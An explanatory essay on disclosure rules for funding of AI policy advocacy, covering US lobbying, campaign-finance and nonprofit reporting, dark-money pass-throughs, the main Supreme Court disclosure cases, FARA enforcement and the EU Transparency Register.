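# Funding Transparency and Hidden Influence in AI Policy Advocacy

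## Who must disclose what: lobbying, campaign and nonprofit money

Funding disclosure means making public who pays for lobbying, campaigning, research or advocacy. The United States has no single law on the subject. Separate federal statutes cover paid lobbyists, money in federal elections, and agents of foreign governments and other foreign interests, while the tax code adds reporting duties for nonprofit organisations. Each has its own trigger, form and timetable, so two organisations can spend the same sum on the same cause and leave very different public records. One organisation's spending can appear in a searchable database within weeks, with names and amounts, while the other's appears in an annual tax return that omits the donors' names.

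Several kinds of organisation use these channels to shape AI policy. They include companies that build AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, suppliers such as the chip maker Nvidia, and investors such as the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. In *The AI Industry's Influence Operation*, the Campaign Legal Center (2026), which campaigns for tighter rules on political money, counts over $180 million in political donations from a small set of these companies and individuals ahead of the 2026 midterm elections. Trade groups lobby on behalf of member companies. Philanthropies, among them Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), fund research and advocacy by others. AI safety groups, such as the Center for AI Safety, try to persuade the public or officials to act on severe risks from AI. Civil society organisations, such as unions, civil rights groups and consumer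 groups, work on AI because of its effects on jobs, privacy or discrimination.

Disclosure rules usually depend more on an organisation's legal form than on its cause. A 501(c)(3), named for a section of the tax code, is a tax-exempt charity or think tank that may do only limited lobbying and may not back candidates. A 501(c)(4) is a nonprofit that may lobby freely and do some election work. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it acts independently of the candidates. A single campaign for or against AI regulation may use all three at once.

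### Five activities and the rules that cover them

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 (LDA) covers direct lobbying at the federal level, which is contact with officials on behalf of someone who pays for it. People who act at the request or direction of a foreign government, political party, company, foundation or person (a "foreign principal") may instead have to register under the Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 (FARA).

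The Lobbying Disclosure Act (LDA) mostly leaves out grassroots lobbying, which urges citizens to press their representatives. The Clerk of the House's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), the official manual, gives the example of a corporation that wants a bypass around a city. It hires one firm to help write a lobbying plan and another to place advertisements telling residents to contact their representatives. The corporation must count the cost of producing the plan as a lobbying expense but may leave out the media fees, which are likely to be most of the spending in a large campaign.

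Companies, trade associations and charities may choose to report lobbying under the tax code's definition, which does include appeals to the public and lobbying of state governments. Those that choose it cannot subtract these costs, so two companies with identical campaigns can file different totals. A box on the form shows which method a company used, but the form doesn't break down the spending.

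The Federal Election Commission (FEC) administers federal campaign finance law, which covers election spending. Corporations may not give to federal candidates, but since the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision in 2010 they may pay for independent expenditures, which are messages calling for a candidate's election or defeat, made without coordinating with any candidate.

No disclosure statute specifically covers think-tank research. Research counts as lobbying under the LDA only if its authors prepare it for use in contacts with officials. A policy paper for general readers does not count, which leaves only the tax rules on charities.

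Whether an advertisement triggers disclosure depends on its content, its medium and who bought it. A broadcast advertisement that refers to a federal candidate within 60 days of a general election, or 30 days of a primary, is an "electioneering communication", and the buyer must report it within 24 hours once spending reaches $10,000. Congress wrote that rule in 2002 and did not extend it to the internet. According to *A Better Balance for Campaign Finance Disclosure* (Vandewalker, 2026), buyers of online advertisements must disclose the cost only if they are FEC-registered committees, or if the advertisement expressly tells people how to vote or asks for a campaign contribution. A nonprofit could run an online advertisement the week before an election that accuses a senator of selling out children to AI companies but doesn't mention voting, and it would not have to report the spending to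 the FEC.

### The Lobbying Disclosure Act

The LDA applies when two things are true together: somebody meets the definition of a lobbyist, and the money passes a threshold.

A lobbyist is someone who is paid by a client, makes more than one lobbying contact for that client, and spends at least 20 percent of the time worked for that client on lobbying activities over any three-month period. Lobbying activities include lobbying contacts and the preparation, planning and background research for them. A lobbying contact is a spoken, written or electronic communication to a covered official about federal law or policy. Covered officials include members of Congress and their staff, the President and Vice President, the staff of the Executive Office of the President, top political appointees, and generals and admirals. Most career civil servants, even senior ones, are not covered, so a company's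 meetings with career technical staff at an agency that writes AI standards would usually not be lobbying contacts.

A single person has to meet every part of the definition of a lobbyist. The Clerk of the House gives the example of a law firm with two lawyers working for the same client. One spends 15 percent of her time for the client on lobbying and speaks to officials, while the other spends 25 percent but never contacts an official. Neither is a lobbyist, so the firm does not have to register, however much the client pays.

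A lobbying firm must register separately for each client, unless its lobbying income from that client is no more than $3,500 in a quarter. A firm that lobbies for a client for free therefore need not register for that client. An organisation with lobbyists on its own staff is exempt if its total lobbying expenses are no more than $16,000 in a quarter. These thresholds took effect in January 2025, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits lobbying reports for Congress, still lists them in *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026). They change with inflation every four years, next in 2029, according to Alliance for Justice's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Thresholds 2025 Update* (2025).

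Those who pass both tests must register within 45 days. From then on they file a report each quarter, the LD-2, within 20 days of the quarter's end. It contains:

- the client's name, with the firm's lobbying income from that client or, for an organisation that lobbies for itself, its total lobbying expenses, to the nearest $10,000;
- the general issue areas and the specific issues, including bill numbers;
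- the chambers of Congress and the federal agencies that the lobbyists contacted;
- the names of the lobbyists who were active in each issue area;
- the interest of any foreign entity that the registrant had to name.

A lobbying report must give more than a bill number, since a reader should be able to tell from it what the client cared about. But the form asks only which chamber or agency the lobbyists contacted, so the report need not name the officials they met or state the client's position.

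A company's reported lobbying expenses include work by people it doesn't have to list as lobbyists. For example, if its chief executive flies to Washington to see a covered official and spends less than 20 percent of his time on lobbying, the company must count the trip and a share of his salary, but his name stays off the report. The total must also include fees to outside lobbying firms and the part of any trade association dues that pays for lobbying.

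Twice a year, lobbyists and the organisations that employ them also report their political contributions of $200 or more. The House and Senate publish all of these filings in searchable online databases. A knowing violation can bring a civil fine of up to $200,000, and a corrupt one up to five years in prison.

The LDA requires less disclosure about the money behind a client. When a coalition or association hires lobbyists, it is the client. The registration must name another organisation as an "affiliate" only if that organisation contributes more than $5,000 a quarter to the lobbying and also takes an active part in planning, supervising or controlling it. In one example from the Clerk of the House, an association need not name a member that pays it $30,000 a month for lobbying, attends the annual meeting and hands over its list of legislative priorities. In another, ten organisations each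 contribute $50,000 to a coalition, which must name the one whose vice president helps direct the strategy. Even when an organisation qualifies as an affiliate, the registrant can often avoid listing it by linking to a web page where the client shows it as a member or contributor.

The test for foreign funders is stricter. A registration must name any foreign entity that owns at least 20 percent of the client, or that plans, controls, finances or subsidises the client's activities "in whole or major part". The guidance treats a 20 percent share of control or supervision as a major part but does not specify an equivalent share for funding.

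### What super PACs and nonprofits must report

Super PACs have the clearest disclosure duties. Like other political committees, they must report to the FEC everyone who gives them more than $200 in an election cycle, including each individual donor's name, mailing address, occupation and employer. The FEC posts these reports on its website. Super PACs must also report independent expenditures of $10,000 or more within 48 hours and, shortly before an election, those of $1,000 or more within 24 hours (Congressional Research Service, *The State of Campaign Finance Policy*, 2025). The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) adds little because the public record is the one at the FEC.

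The weak point in super PAC disclosure is that a donor can be another organisation. The super PAC reports whoever wrote the cheque, and if that was a 501(c)(4) group, the people who funded the group may stay hidden. The Congressional Research Service pointed this out in 2016 in *Super PACs in Federal Elections*, and the practice is now routine. Four super PACs that work on House and Senate races took $197.7 million from their affiliated non-disclosing groups between January 2025 and June 2026, according to Issue One's *Top super PACs raise nearly $200 million and counting from secret donors* (2026). An organisation that passes money on like this is called a pass-through, and political spending whose original donors are not public is called dark money. Vandewalker reports $1.9 billion of dark money in the 2024 election cycle, nearly double the previous record.

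A 501(c)(4) group files an annual return with the IRS, Form 990, which the public can read. An attachment, Schedule B, covers large contributors. The group used to have to give the IRS their names, but under regulations issued in May 2020 it reports only the amounts and keeps the names in its own files in case of an examination (Inside Political Law, *Reporting Donors' Names to IRS No Longer Required for Certain Nonprofits*, 2020). The change did not reduce what the public can see, because the law already barred the IRS from releasing the names (Arnold & Porter, *IRS Issues Final Regulations on Donor Reporting Requirements for Tax-Exempt Organizations*, 2020).

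A 501(c)(3) charity must give the IRS the names and addresses of its substantial contributors, but the public version of its return omits them. Private foundations, which are typically funded by one family or company, are the exception. Their donor lists and the grants they make are public.

A 501(c)(4) group that is not a political committee must file with the FEC once its independent expenditures on candidate advertisements pass $250 in a year. Which donors the filing must name has been in dispute since 2012, when Crossroads GPS, a 501(c)(4) affiliate of a large Republican super PAC, spent money on an Ohio Senate race and named no donors. According to State and Federal Communications (2020), Crossroads GPS argued that nobody had given money for those particular advertisements, and the FEC's regulation at the time required groups to disclose only gifts of that kind. A federal court struck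 the regulation down in 2018, and the FEC removed it in 2022.

Opinions differ on what replaced it. Inside Political Law's *FEC Commissioners Issue New Guidance on Donor Disclosure* (2022) describes a broad duty on such groups to name their donors. The law firm Wiley's newsletter *FEC Emergency Rule Affirms Greater Donor Disclosure Requirements for Nonprofits* summarises a statement by the three Republican commissioners of the time, who said a group must name only donors who designated their money for political use. The Congressional Research Service also describes the duty in terms of designated gifts. The FEC needs four of six votes to take enforcement action, so three commissioners with the narrow view could block a case. In practice, donors can therefore avoid being named by not designating their money for political use.

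The FEC lost its four-member quorum at the end of April 2025, so it could not settle the question for most of 2025 and 2026. *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* (Greenwood, 2026) reported on 7 December 2026 that the agency had gone 19 months without a quorum and had built up more than 300 enforcement matters, roughly a third of them close to the five-year limit for seeking penalties. The Senate was expected to confirm two new commissioners that evening. The agency kept publishing reports during this time, so the filings of those who chose to comply stayed available.

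### One million dollars by six routes

Suppose a US company that builds AI models spends $1 million on policy in February of an election year, all of it on one of five things: its own lobbyists, a super PAC, a 501(c)(4) group that lobbies on AI, a grant to a 501(c)(3) think tank, or influencers who post about AI regulation. In a sixth case, a foreign foundation gives $1 million to a US charity that works on AI policy. All the nonprofits use the calendar year as their tax year.

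| Route | What the public can see | Where | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house lobbyists | The company's name, total lobbying expenses, issues and bills, chambers and agencies, lobbyists' names | House and Senate lobbying databases | By 20 April |
| Super PAC | The company's name, the amount and the date; also what the super PAC spends | FEC website | 20 March or 15 April, depending on the super PAC's filing schedule |
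| 501(c)(4) group | The group's total income and spending. The company's name only if it helps run the group's lobbying, or if it designates the gift for candidate advertisements | Form 990; lobbying databases or FEC website in the exceptional cases | Form 990 in May to November of the next year; the other filings sooner |
| Think-tank grant | The think tank's total income. The company's name only if the think tank or the company chooses to publish it | Form 990; the think tank's own website | May to November of the next year; voluntary notices at any time |
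| Paid influencers | Usually nothing. If the posts call for a vote for or against a federal candidate, the company must report the cost | FEC website, in that case only | Within 48 hours, or 24 hours close to an election |
| Foreign foundation's grant to a US charity | The charity's total income. The foundation's name if the charity is an LDA registrant and the foundation finances it in major part, or if the charity has to register under FARA | Form 990; lobbying databases; the Justice Department's FARA website | Form 990 in May to November of the next year; LDA registration within 45 days of the duty arising |

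The company's name reliably appears in only two of its five cases. The timing of disclosure matters nearly as much. The Form 990 for a gift made in February arrives at least 15 months later, after the November election, and still does not name the donor.

Paying influencers is the least visible route. No federal election rule requires them to tell their audience who paid for a political post, and Vandewalker argues that this omission does more harm than it would in ordinary advertising, because viewers may not realise they are watching paid content. If the company reports its lobbying under the tax definition, its quarterly lobbying total would include the million, but the report would not connect the money to the posts.

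The foreign foundation has fewer options than the company and, in one respect, a heavier disclosure duty. It cannot give to a super PAC, because federal law bars foreign nationals from spending on federal, state or local elections. If it funds a large enough share of the budget of a charity that lobbies, its name can appear in the lobbying database. An American company that gave the same charity the same million, and took no part in its lobbying, would not be listed.

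The company could also combine routes. If it gives the million to the 501(c)(4) group in February and the group passes it to a super PAC in September, the FEC's website will list the group as the donor. An original-source disclosure rule would reveal the company by tracing the money through intermediaries to whoever first gave it, but federal elections have no such rule. Since 2010, the House has passed several versions of the DISCLOSE Act, which would make groups that spend on elections name their large donors, but none has become law.

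### The European Union's register

The European Union's Parliament, Council and Commission share one Transparency Register under a 2021 agreement. No statute requires lobbyists to register, but the institutions make registration a condition of things lobbyists want, such as meetings with commissioners and passes to the Parliament's buildings. The definition of lobbying is also broader than the LDA's, covering public campaigns, position papers and commissioned research intended to influence EU policy, regardless of how much time anyone spends on them.

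Companies publish their estimated yearly lobbying costs as a range, and consultancies list their clients. Think tanks and other non-commercial registrants publish their total budget and must name any contributor whose gift exceeds both €10,000 and 10 percent of that budget. A registered think tank with a budget of €5 million would therefore have to name an AI company that gave it a million-dollar grant, but one with a budget of €20 million would not.

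## The arguments for naming funders and for protecting them

Supporters of funding disclosure usually argue first that people who know who paid for a message can ask what the payer stands to gain from it. Suppose a think tank publishes a report against licensing AI models. Readers may check its cost estimates more carefully if they know that a company that would need a licence paid for the work. They may equally want to know if a philanthropy committed to licensing paid for a report supporting it.

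Disclosure can also help voters hold officials to account. If a senator drops a bill, reporters can start investigating why from a record of who funded the campaign against it. The prospect of such a record may deter corruption, because a donor who expects publicity has more to lose by asking for a favour. Regulators also need donors' names to enforce other rules, such as the ban on foreign spending in US elections.

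These arguments do not all require the same kind of disclosure. An audience can weigh a message by its source only if the source is made public while the message still matters. A regulator enforcing a ban needs the names but could keep them confidential.

The main argument for protecting funders is that naming them exposes them to reprisal. Employers, customers or strangers online may punish people for supporting an unpopular cause, and people who expect this may stop giving, which lawyers call a chilling effect. Officials may also retaliate, using a donor list to choose whom to audit or investigate. Confidential filing doesn't protect against that, since the officials hold the list.

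Disclosure also costs small groups more relative to their size. A large company already employs lawyers who can work out whether it must file, while a group with three staff has to hire one or avoid activities that might require filing. Disclosure can also draw attention away from the argument. Who paid for a cost estimate doesn't determine whether it is right, but an opponent who can point to an awkward donor may never answer the estimate.

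The US Supreme Court has weighed these arguments since the 1950s, mostly under the First Amendment, which protects speech and association. Its rulings limit what governments can force groups to disclose, but a think tank can still name its funders voluntarily, and a newspaper can still find out who they are.

### Membership lists and campaign donors

In 1956 the Attorney General of Alabama sued to expel the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), the civil rights organisation, because it had never registered as an out-of-state corporation. A state court ordered it to hand over its records. The NAACP turned over nearly everything, including the names of its directors and officers, but withheld the names of its ordinary members. The court fined it $100,000.

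The Supreme Court threw out the fine in *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958). The NAACP had given uncontested evidence that members had lost jobs and faced economic reprisals and threats when their membership became known. Alabama argued that private citizens, not the state, had done this. The justices answered that private hostility took hold only after the state had forced the names out. Alabama therefore needed a "controlling justification" but had none. The membership list had no substantial bearing on whether the NAACP was operating in Alabama, and the organisation already admitted that it was.

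The ruling protected rank-and-file members. The NAACP did not object to naming its officers and employees, and the Court distinguished the case from rules that make paid solicitors identify themselves. The ruling therefore gives strong support to a small donor who has reason to fear exposure, and much less to a lobbyist or a company.

Eighteen years later the justices reviewed the modern federal campaign finance law, which required political committees to report the name, address and occupation of everyone who gave more than $100 in a year. The challengers accepted disclosure in general but argued that the law went too far, especially in covering small gifts and donors to minor parties and independent candidates.

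The Supreme Court in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) upheld the rules under a test called "exacting scrutiny", which requires a "substantial relation" between an important government interest and the information that the law demands. It identified three interests:

- voters learn where a candidate's money comes from, and so which interests the candidate is likely to respond to;
- publicity deters corruption and the appearance of it;
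- the records help regulators detect violations of the limits on contributions.

The Court conceded that disclosure would deter some people from giving and might expose others to harassment. It also accepted that the case for disclosure is weaker for minor parties. Voters learn less from the donor list of a party with a definite ideology because they already know its position, while they may learn little from the label "Republican" or "Democrat". Minor parties are also less likely to win, so donors have less reason to corrupt them, and a fall in donations could end them. The same reasoning might apply to advocacy groups today. Readers probably learn more from the donor list of a think tank with a neutral name and broad interests than from that of a group that exists to promote one well-known position.

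But the Court refused to exempt minor parties as a class. To be exempt, a party must show a "reasonable probability" that disclosure will bring threats, harassment or reprisals from officials or private parties. A dissenting judge in the lower court had objected that a party would need witnesses too frightened to donate but not too frightened to testify. In response, the justices accepted looser proof, such as past harassment of members or, for a new party, the treatment of groups with similar views. In 1982 the Court used this exemption to shield donors to the Socialist Workers Party.

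### Foreign films and anonymous leaflets

*Buckley* was about donor lists, while the next case was about a label the government attached to the message itself. Barry Keene, a California state senator, wanted to show three films from the National Film Board of Canada, one on nuclear war and two on acid rain. The Justice Department had classified them as "political propaganda", the term that FARA then used for material meant to influence Americans on foreign policy and related matters. Keene feared that showing them would hurt his career, and he submitted a Gallup poll in which 49.1 percent of respondents were less inclined to vote for a candidate who had shown foreign films with that classification.

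The Supreme Court in *Meese v. Keene* (1987) agreed that the risk to Keene's reputation gave him the right to sue, but ruled against him 5–3. Justice Stevens wrote for the majority that FARA defined "political propaganda" neutrally, to cover both accurate and misleading material, and that Keene remained free to show the films and explain why he agreed with them. In the majority's view, Congress had required additional facts that would help the public evaluate the films, without banning them. Because the majority found no burden on speech, it did not consider whether the government had a strong enough reason for using the term.

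Justice Blackmun, in dissent, thought the majority should have considered how people react to the word "propaganda" rather than how the statute defined it. He argued that Congress wanted the label to discourage speech, quoting the House committee behind the 1938 law, which had hoped that a "spotlight of pitiless publicity" would deter foreign propaganda. He also noted that the Justice Department let exhibitors remove the notice naming the films' foreign source, so audiences might never learn that useful fact while the damaging classification stayed in place.

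The majority said there was no evidence that the term had reduced the distribution of foreign films, although Stevens noted elsewhere in the opinion that potential customers had turned down one of the three because of its classification. Congress has since replaced the phrase in FARA with "informational materials", but the law still calls registrants "agents of a foreign principal".

By contrast, the Supreme Court protected anonymous leafleting in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995). Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a school tax at a public meeting in 1988, some of them signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". Ohio law required campaign literature to carry the name and address of whoever issued it, and the state's elections commission fined her $100, according to the FEC's summary of the case. Justice Stevens noted in the Court's opinion that there was no suggestion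 the leaflets were false.

The Court struck down the Ohio law. It again applied "exacting scrutiny", but in a stricter sense than in *Buckley*, requiring the law to be narrowly tailored to an overriding state interest. Ohio argued that the law was meant to inform voters and prevent fraud. The majority replied that the name of a private citizen whom readers do not know adds little to their ability to judge a leaflet, and that Ohio had other laws against fraud. It distinguished *Buckley* as a case about money in candidate elections, where there is a risk of corruption. Justice Scalia and Chief Justice Rehnquist dissented.

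*McIntyre* protects people who speak for themselves. Its reasoning is harder to apply to an influencer who posts about AI regulation for an undisclosed fee, because viewers aren't told the sponsor's name and could learn a good deal from it.

### Citizens United and the charities' donor lists

*Citizens United v. FEC* (2010) is famous for letting corporations spend freely on elections, but it also contains a strong endorsement of disclosure. Citizens United, a nonprofit corporation, had made a documentary critical of Hillary Clinton, then a presidential candidate, and planned to advertise it on television during the 2008 primaries. It asked the courts to exempt the film and the advertisements from rules on naming the sponsor and reporting the spending.

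Eight of the nine justices upheld those rules. They applied the exacting scrutiny standard from *Buckley* and held that disclosure rules may cover advertisements that mention a candidate shortly before an election, even if they do not urge a vote. Citizens United had been naming its donors for years and could not point to any harassment. Justice Kennedy wrote that transparency lets voters "give proper weight to different speakers and messages". Disclosure was part of the Court's case for removing the spending limits. The Campaign Legal Center argues that voters got the spending without the transparency, and the growth of dark money supports that complaint.

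The most recent of the six cases, the Supreme Court's *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), concerned donor names that the public was not supposed to see. California required charities that raise money in the state to give its Attorney General their Schedule B, the tax attachment that lists large donors. Two conservative charities refused and showed that people had threatened them in the past. For example, a contractor at the Americans for Prosperity Foundation had written online that he could easily walk into the chief executive's office and slit his throat.

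California had also failed to keep the forms confidential. The foundation found nearly 2,000 Schedule Bs on the Attorney General's public website, and its expert could open hundreds of thousands of confidential documents by changing one digit in a web address. The trial judge found no concrete instance in which collecting the forms in advance had helped an investigation.

The Court voted six to three to strike down the requirement for all charities, not just these two. It also tightened the test. A disclosure rule must still have a substantial relation to an important interest, but it must now also be narrowly tailored to that interest, though it need not be the least restrictive option. California was collecting sensitive information from about 60,000 charities a year when it could have sent a subpoena or an audit letter to the few it suspected. Chief Justice Roberts said the risk of a chilling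 effect was enough, whether or not the names ever became public.

Justice Sotomayor's dissent is the best answer to this reasoning. She wrote that earlier cases had required challengers to show that disclosure would probably harm someone, and that the majority had dropped this requirement. She accepted that donors to these two charities would face threats if their names came out, but said that California had since improved its security and that nobody had shown a confidential filing would hurt donors to an orchestra or a food bank. State investigators testified that they used the forms "all the time", including to spot donors using a charity as a pass-through. She added that most donors like publicity, citing a study in which anonymous gifts made up less than one percent of donations to Yale Law School, Harvard Law School and Carnegie Mellon University. But university donors are a poor guide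 to donors who back contested causes, whom anonymity is meant to protect.

The justices split along ideological lines, but groups outside the Court did so less consistently. *Brief Amici Curiae of the American Civil Liberties Union*, which the NAACP Legal Defense Fund joined, supported the two conservative charities.

The reach of *Bonta* is less clear. *The Supreme Court Strikes Down California's Charitable Donors Disclosure Law*, a UC Law SF commentary published on the day of the decision, warned that the ruling also threatened campaign finance disclosure. The majority's reasoning seems to fit campaign finance rules less well, because a subpoena after the fact can replace a filing meant to help investigators but cannot inform voters before they vote. A law that made every 501(c)(3) charity publish all its donors, whatever the charity did, would be much more like California's. One that covered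 only large gifts for lobbying or election work would probably have a better chance in court.

### Disclosure as a weapon

Most of these cases concern whether exposure hurts the people a law names. Nick Robinson examines what happens when a government chooses whom to expose in *"Foreign Agents" in an Interconnected World* (Duke Law Journal, 2020). Robinson is a lawyer at the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ICNL), which campaigns to narrow FARA and helps nonprofits deal with such laws.

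His argument begins with FARA's breadth. The law covers people who act for private foreign principals as well as for governments. ICNL (2026) explains in its guide to the law that Congress did not define the "request" that can make someone an agent, and that covered activities include trying to influence the American public on US policy. The limits of the exemptions are also vague, and the person claiming one must prove it applies.

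Read literally, the law may therefore put many people in breach, and the Justice Department decides which of them to pursue. A government that dislikes a group can demand that it register, which brings legal bills, audits and stigma, and can describe the demand as neutral transparency. Robinson examines three cases of US enforcement that he considers arguably political, and argues that stronger enforcement would make the problem worse. Other governments, including Russia's and Hungary's, have used comparable laws against their critics, often citing FARA as a model.

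In *FARA in Focus*, Rebo (2022) similarly concludes from the Russian example that the department's discretion is the main barrier between FARA and that outcome. The department's use of that discretion can change quickly. ICNL reports that in February 2025 the Attorney General told prosecutors to limit criminal FARA cases to conduct resembling espionage. That September, President Trump directed terrorism task forces to investigate nonprofits with close foreign ties for possible violations.

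*Meese v. Keene* does not settle this argument. The majority was reassured that the Justice Department had applied its label to films from allies as well as adversaries. Robinson worries about a government that would be less even-handed.

The best reply is that FARA makes foreign lobbying visible. On the day of the Quincy Institute's online discussion *A New Era of Foreign Lobbying Transparency* (2024), the register listed 2,300 agents working for 730 foreign principals from about 150 countries, and the host said he knew those figures only because of FARA. Robinson himself accepts that the law has provided needed transparency about foreign governments' lobbying. Repealing disclosure would help those who want to hide, and a government intent on punishing critics could still use tax audits or grant conditions. On this view, selective enforcement is a reason to write clearer laws and keep prosecutors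 independent.

Robinson would accept much of that. He considers disclosure most justified for people who clearly act at the direction or control of a foreign government or party, and for core democratic activities such as lobbying and electioneering. The remaining dispute is over whether reform or stricter enforcement should come first. Robinson's *The Foreign Agents Registration Act is Broken* (2019) called stepping up enforcement before reform "a recipe for disaster". By contrast, *Whose Thinking?*, a note in the Columbia Journal of Transnational Law, describes FARA as "barely enforced" and proposes reforms that would ease some of the disclosure pressure on think tanks and add more elsewhere.

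Robinson's case is strong against a broad, vague law whose enforcement depends on the goodwill of whoever is in office, but much weaker against a narrow law that applies to foreign and domestic funders alike and has a clear trigger, such as a set amount spent on lobbying. The remaining risk is that a later legislature can widen the narrow law.

### Four claims to test

The justices mostly assumed the facts their arguments depend on. In *Buckley* they assumed that voters would use donor information, and in *Bonta* the majority inferred from the risk of a chilling effect that the effect was widespread. The case for disclosure rests on four testable claims.

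1. The people whom a disclosure law covers comply with it. Audits can check the accuracy of the reports that people file, but it is much harder to count those who should have filed and did not. If the evasive stay off the register, the honest bear the costs alone.

2. The disclosed information reveals what matters. A useful record would show who first gave the money, how much, and for what purpose, early enough to affect a decision. A filing that names only a pass-through satisfies the law and tells the reader little.

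3. Audiences use the information, and use it sensibly. Voters, reporters or officials should discount a message more when the funder has a stake in it. If they discount every message that carries a funding notice, or react to the word "foreign" whatever the content, disclosure is producing the prejudice that Keene feared. His poll is weak evidence either way, because it asked people to imagine a candidate and tested the phrase "political propaganda" more than the fact of Canadian funding.

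4. Disclosure does not silence legitimate groups. The relevant signs are donors who stop giving, groups that close or drop a subject, and staff who refuse work that would put them on a register. Some loss is the intended effect, since a covert influence campaign that gives up when it has to name its sponsor is a success for the law. The test is whether groups with nothing improper to hide also withdraw, and whether officials pick out their critics.

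## How the US Foreign Agents Registration Act has been read and enforced

People often find it hard to tell whether the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) covers them. The text is broad, few courts have interpreted it, and much of the available guidance consists of Justice Department letters to people who asked whether they must register. The department's FARA Unit, which keeps the register, publishes many of these letters as advisory opinions with the names redacted.

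A registrant must file details of its agreement with the foreign principal and the money it receives, and update the filing every six months. Each employee who works on the principal's behalf files a separate form. Materials the registrant distributes must state that it acts for the foreign principal. Anyone who wilfully fails to register faces up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine.

### The four-part test, applied to a British grant

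Suppose a US charity that works on AI policy accepts a grant from a private British foundation. It spends the money on briefings for congressional staff and on reports that tell general readers how the United States should regulate AI models. The charity must register under FARA if the foundation is a foreign principal, the charity acts as its agent, the law covers the work, and no exemption applies.

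The British foundation is a foreign principal because the term covers private organisations abroad as well as governments, whether or not their country is a US ally.

It is harder to tell who counts as an agent. In ordinary law, an agent has agreed to act under someone else's control, but FARA also covers anyone who acts at a foreign principal's "request". A federal appeals court confirmed in 1982 that this is broader than the ordinary definition, in a case about the Irish Northern Aid Committee, a New York group that raised money for Irish republicans. The court asked only whether the public ought to know about the relationship. ICNL notes that some courts also require a request to be directed at specific people. A British funder who tells a conference that somebody should campaign for AI licensing has therefore probably not made a request, but one who suggests it to the charity's director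 may have.

When the Justice Department asked for comments on its rules in 2021, several people wanted it to adopt the ordinary definition of an agent, and one wanted it to presume that tax-exempt nonprofits pursuing their own missions are not agents. The department's proposed rule, *Amending and Clarifying Foreign Agents Registration Act Regulations* (2025), did neither. The department said that whether someone is an agent depends too much on the facts of each case for a rule to settle it, and that anyone in doubt should ask for an advisory opinion.

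FARA's definition of an agent also covers someone who acts at the request of a person whose activities a foreign principal finances "in whole or in major part". This wording does not make the recipient of a large foreign grant an agent just because of the grant. But if the foundation pays for most of the charity's AI project, and the charity asks a publicity firm to promote it, the firm might count as an agent of a foundation it has never dealt with. The Act does not say how large a "major part" is.

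Whether a grantee counts as a foreign agent often depends on the grant agreement. ICNL's *FARA Advisory Opinions Impacting Nonprofits* describes a peace organisation that called its 2021 grant from a foreign government "no strings attached". The department still found an agency relationship, because the agreement required the organisation to fulfil set objectives and submit a final report, as many ordinary foundation grants do. By contrast, a nonprofit that lobbied Congress to strengthen another country's security was not an agent, because it had acted on its own initiative. The department would probably treat the AI charity as an agent if its grant agreement sets out what the money is for.

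FARA also covers the charity's work. Both its briefings and its reports for general readers count as "political activities," although the Lobbying Disclosure Act (LDA) would not cover the reports.

Most of the exemptions do not help the charity. The Justice Department does not apply the academic exemption to political activities, and the commercial exemption covers only nonpolitical work. Registering under the Lobbying Disclosure Act (LDA) can replace registering under FARA, but only if the LDA registration covers the charity's work for the foundation. The charity would then be describing itself as the foundation's lobbyist, a relationship it wants to deny. Whether it must register under FARA therefore depends on the exemption for activities "not serving predominantly a foreign interest".

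### One grant, three letters

The best guide to that exemption is correspondence that the Justice Department (2024) published with its final letter, dated 14 March 2024. A US advocacy group had received a grant from a foreign nonprofit and planned to use it to approach American decision-makers and investors and to press the administration to adopt a policy that is redacted in the published version.

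In September 2023 the FARA Unit told the group to register within 30 days. It found that the group was under the funder's direction or control because the group's work followed the terms of the grant agreement. The group had relied on its LDA registration, but that registration did not mention the funder.

The group then claimed that its work did not predominantly serve a foreign interest. In November the unit rejected this too and gave the group 10 days to register. The unit reasoned that the funder had awarded the grant on condition that the group use it for the funder's purposes, which is true of most project grants. It added that its conclusion would hold even if no foreign government were involved.

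In December the group's lawyers called and sent more information. They said that the project fitted the group's mission and reflected only its own views, that no funder directed its staff, that the foreign funder had not dictated methods or milestones, and that the project had continued after the grant ran out. In March the unit reversed its position and said it would not contest the exemption. It accepted that the funder had not "significantly influenced" the work and that no foreign government or party had directed the work or directly benefited from it.

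The unit considered the same grant throughout, and the group won by supplying evidence of its independence. The AI charity would want to show that it designed its own project, held its views before the grant and would continue without the money. Its case would be weaker if the foundation had written the project brief, and much weaker if the British government had influenced the work through the foundation.

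Later opinions are hard to reconcile. In October 2024 the department told a US consultant to register for urging sanctions on another country's fossil fuels on behalf of a foreign nonprofit, because the work served American interests only incidentally. In June 2025 it exempted a US nonprofit even though a foreign organisation could appoint its director and replace its board members. The nonprofit published reports recommending policy changes for online platforms and governments, and the department stressed that its work dealt entirely with "conduct and harms in the United States". On this reasoning, the AI charity might be more likely to be exempt if it campaigned for an American licensing law than for an international treaty.

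Lawyers disagree about where the department is heading. Under a 2003 regulation, it had long exempted work for private foreign organisations unless a foreign government or political party directed the work or was meant to benefit from it. Under that approach, the charity would be exempt if it showed that its British funder had no such ties. *DOJ Sort of Releases Six New FARA Advisory Opinions*, on FARA.us, a website run by the law firm Caplin & Drysdale, describes the 2025 letters as drifting back to this approach. Morrison Foerster's *New Advisory Opinions Expand FARA's Reach* (2026) describes some of the same letters as continuing a narrower approach, in which the department first considers whether foreign interests of any kind outweigh domestic ones. The June 2025 result supports FARA.us, because the department would probably have refused an exemption to a foreign-controlled nonprofit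 if it had weighed the interests strictly. But Morrison Foerster also cites a May 2025 letter in which the department refused the exemption partly because an intergovernmental organisation is not a "foreign corporation". That reasoning might also apply to a British foundation, which is not an ordinary corporation either.

The 2025 letters are also unusual as guidance because the department posted the 17 opinions that autumn without announcement and soon took them down.

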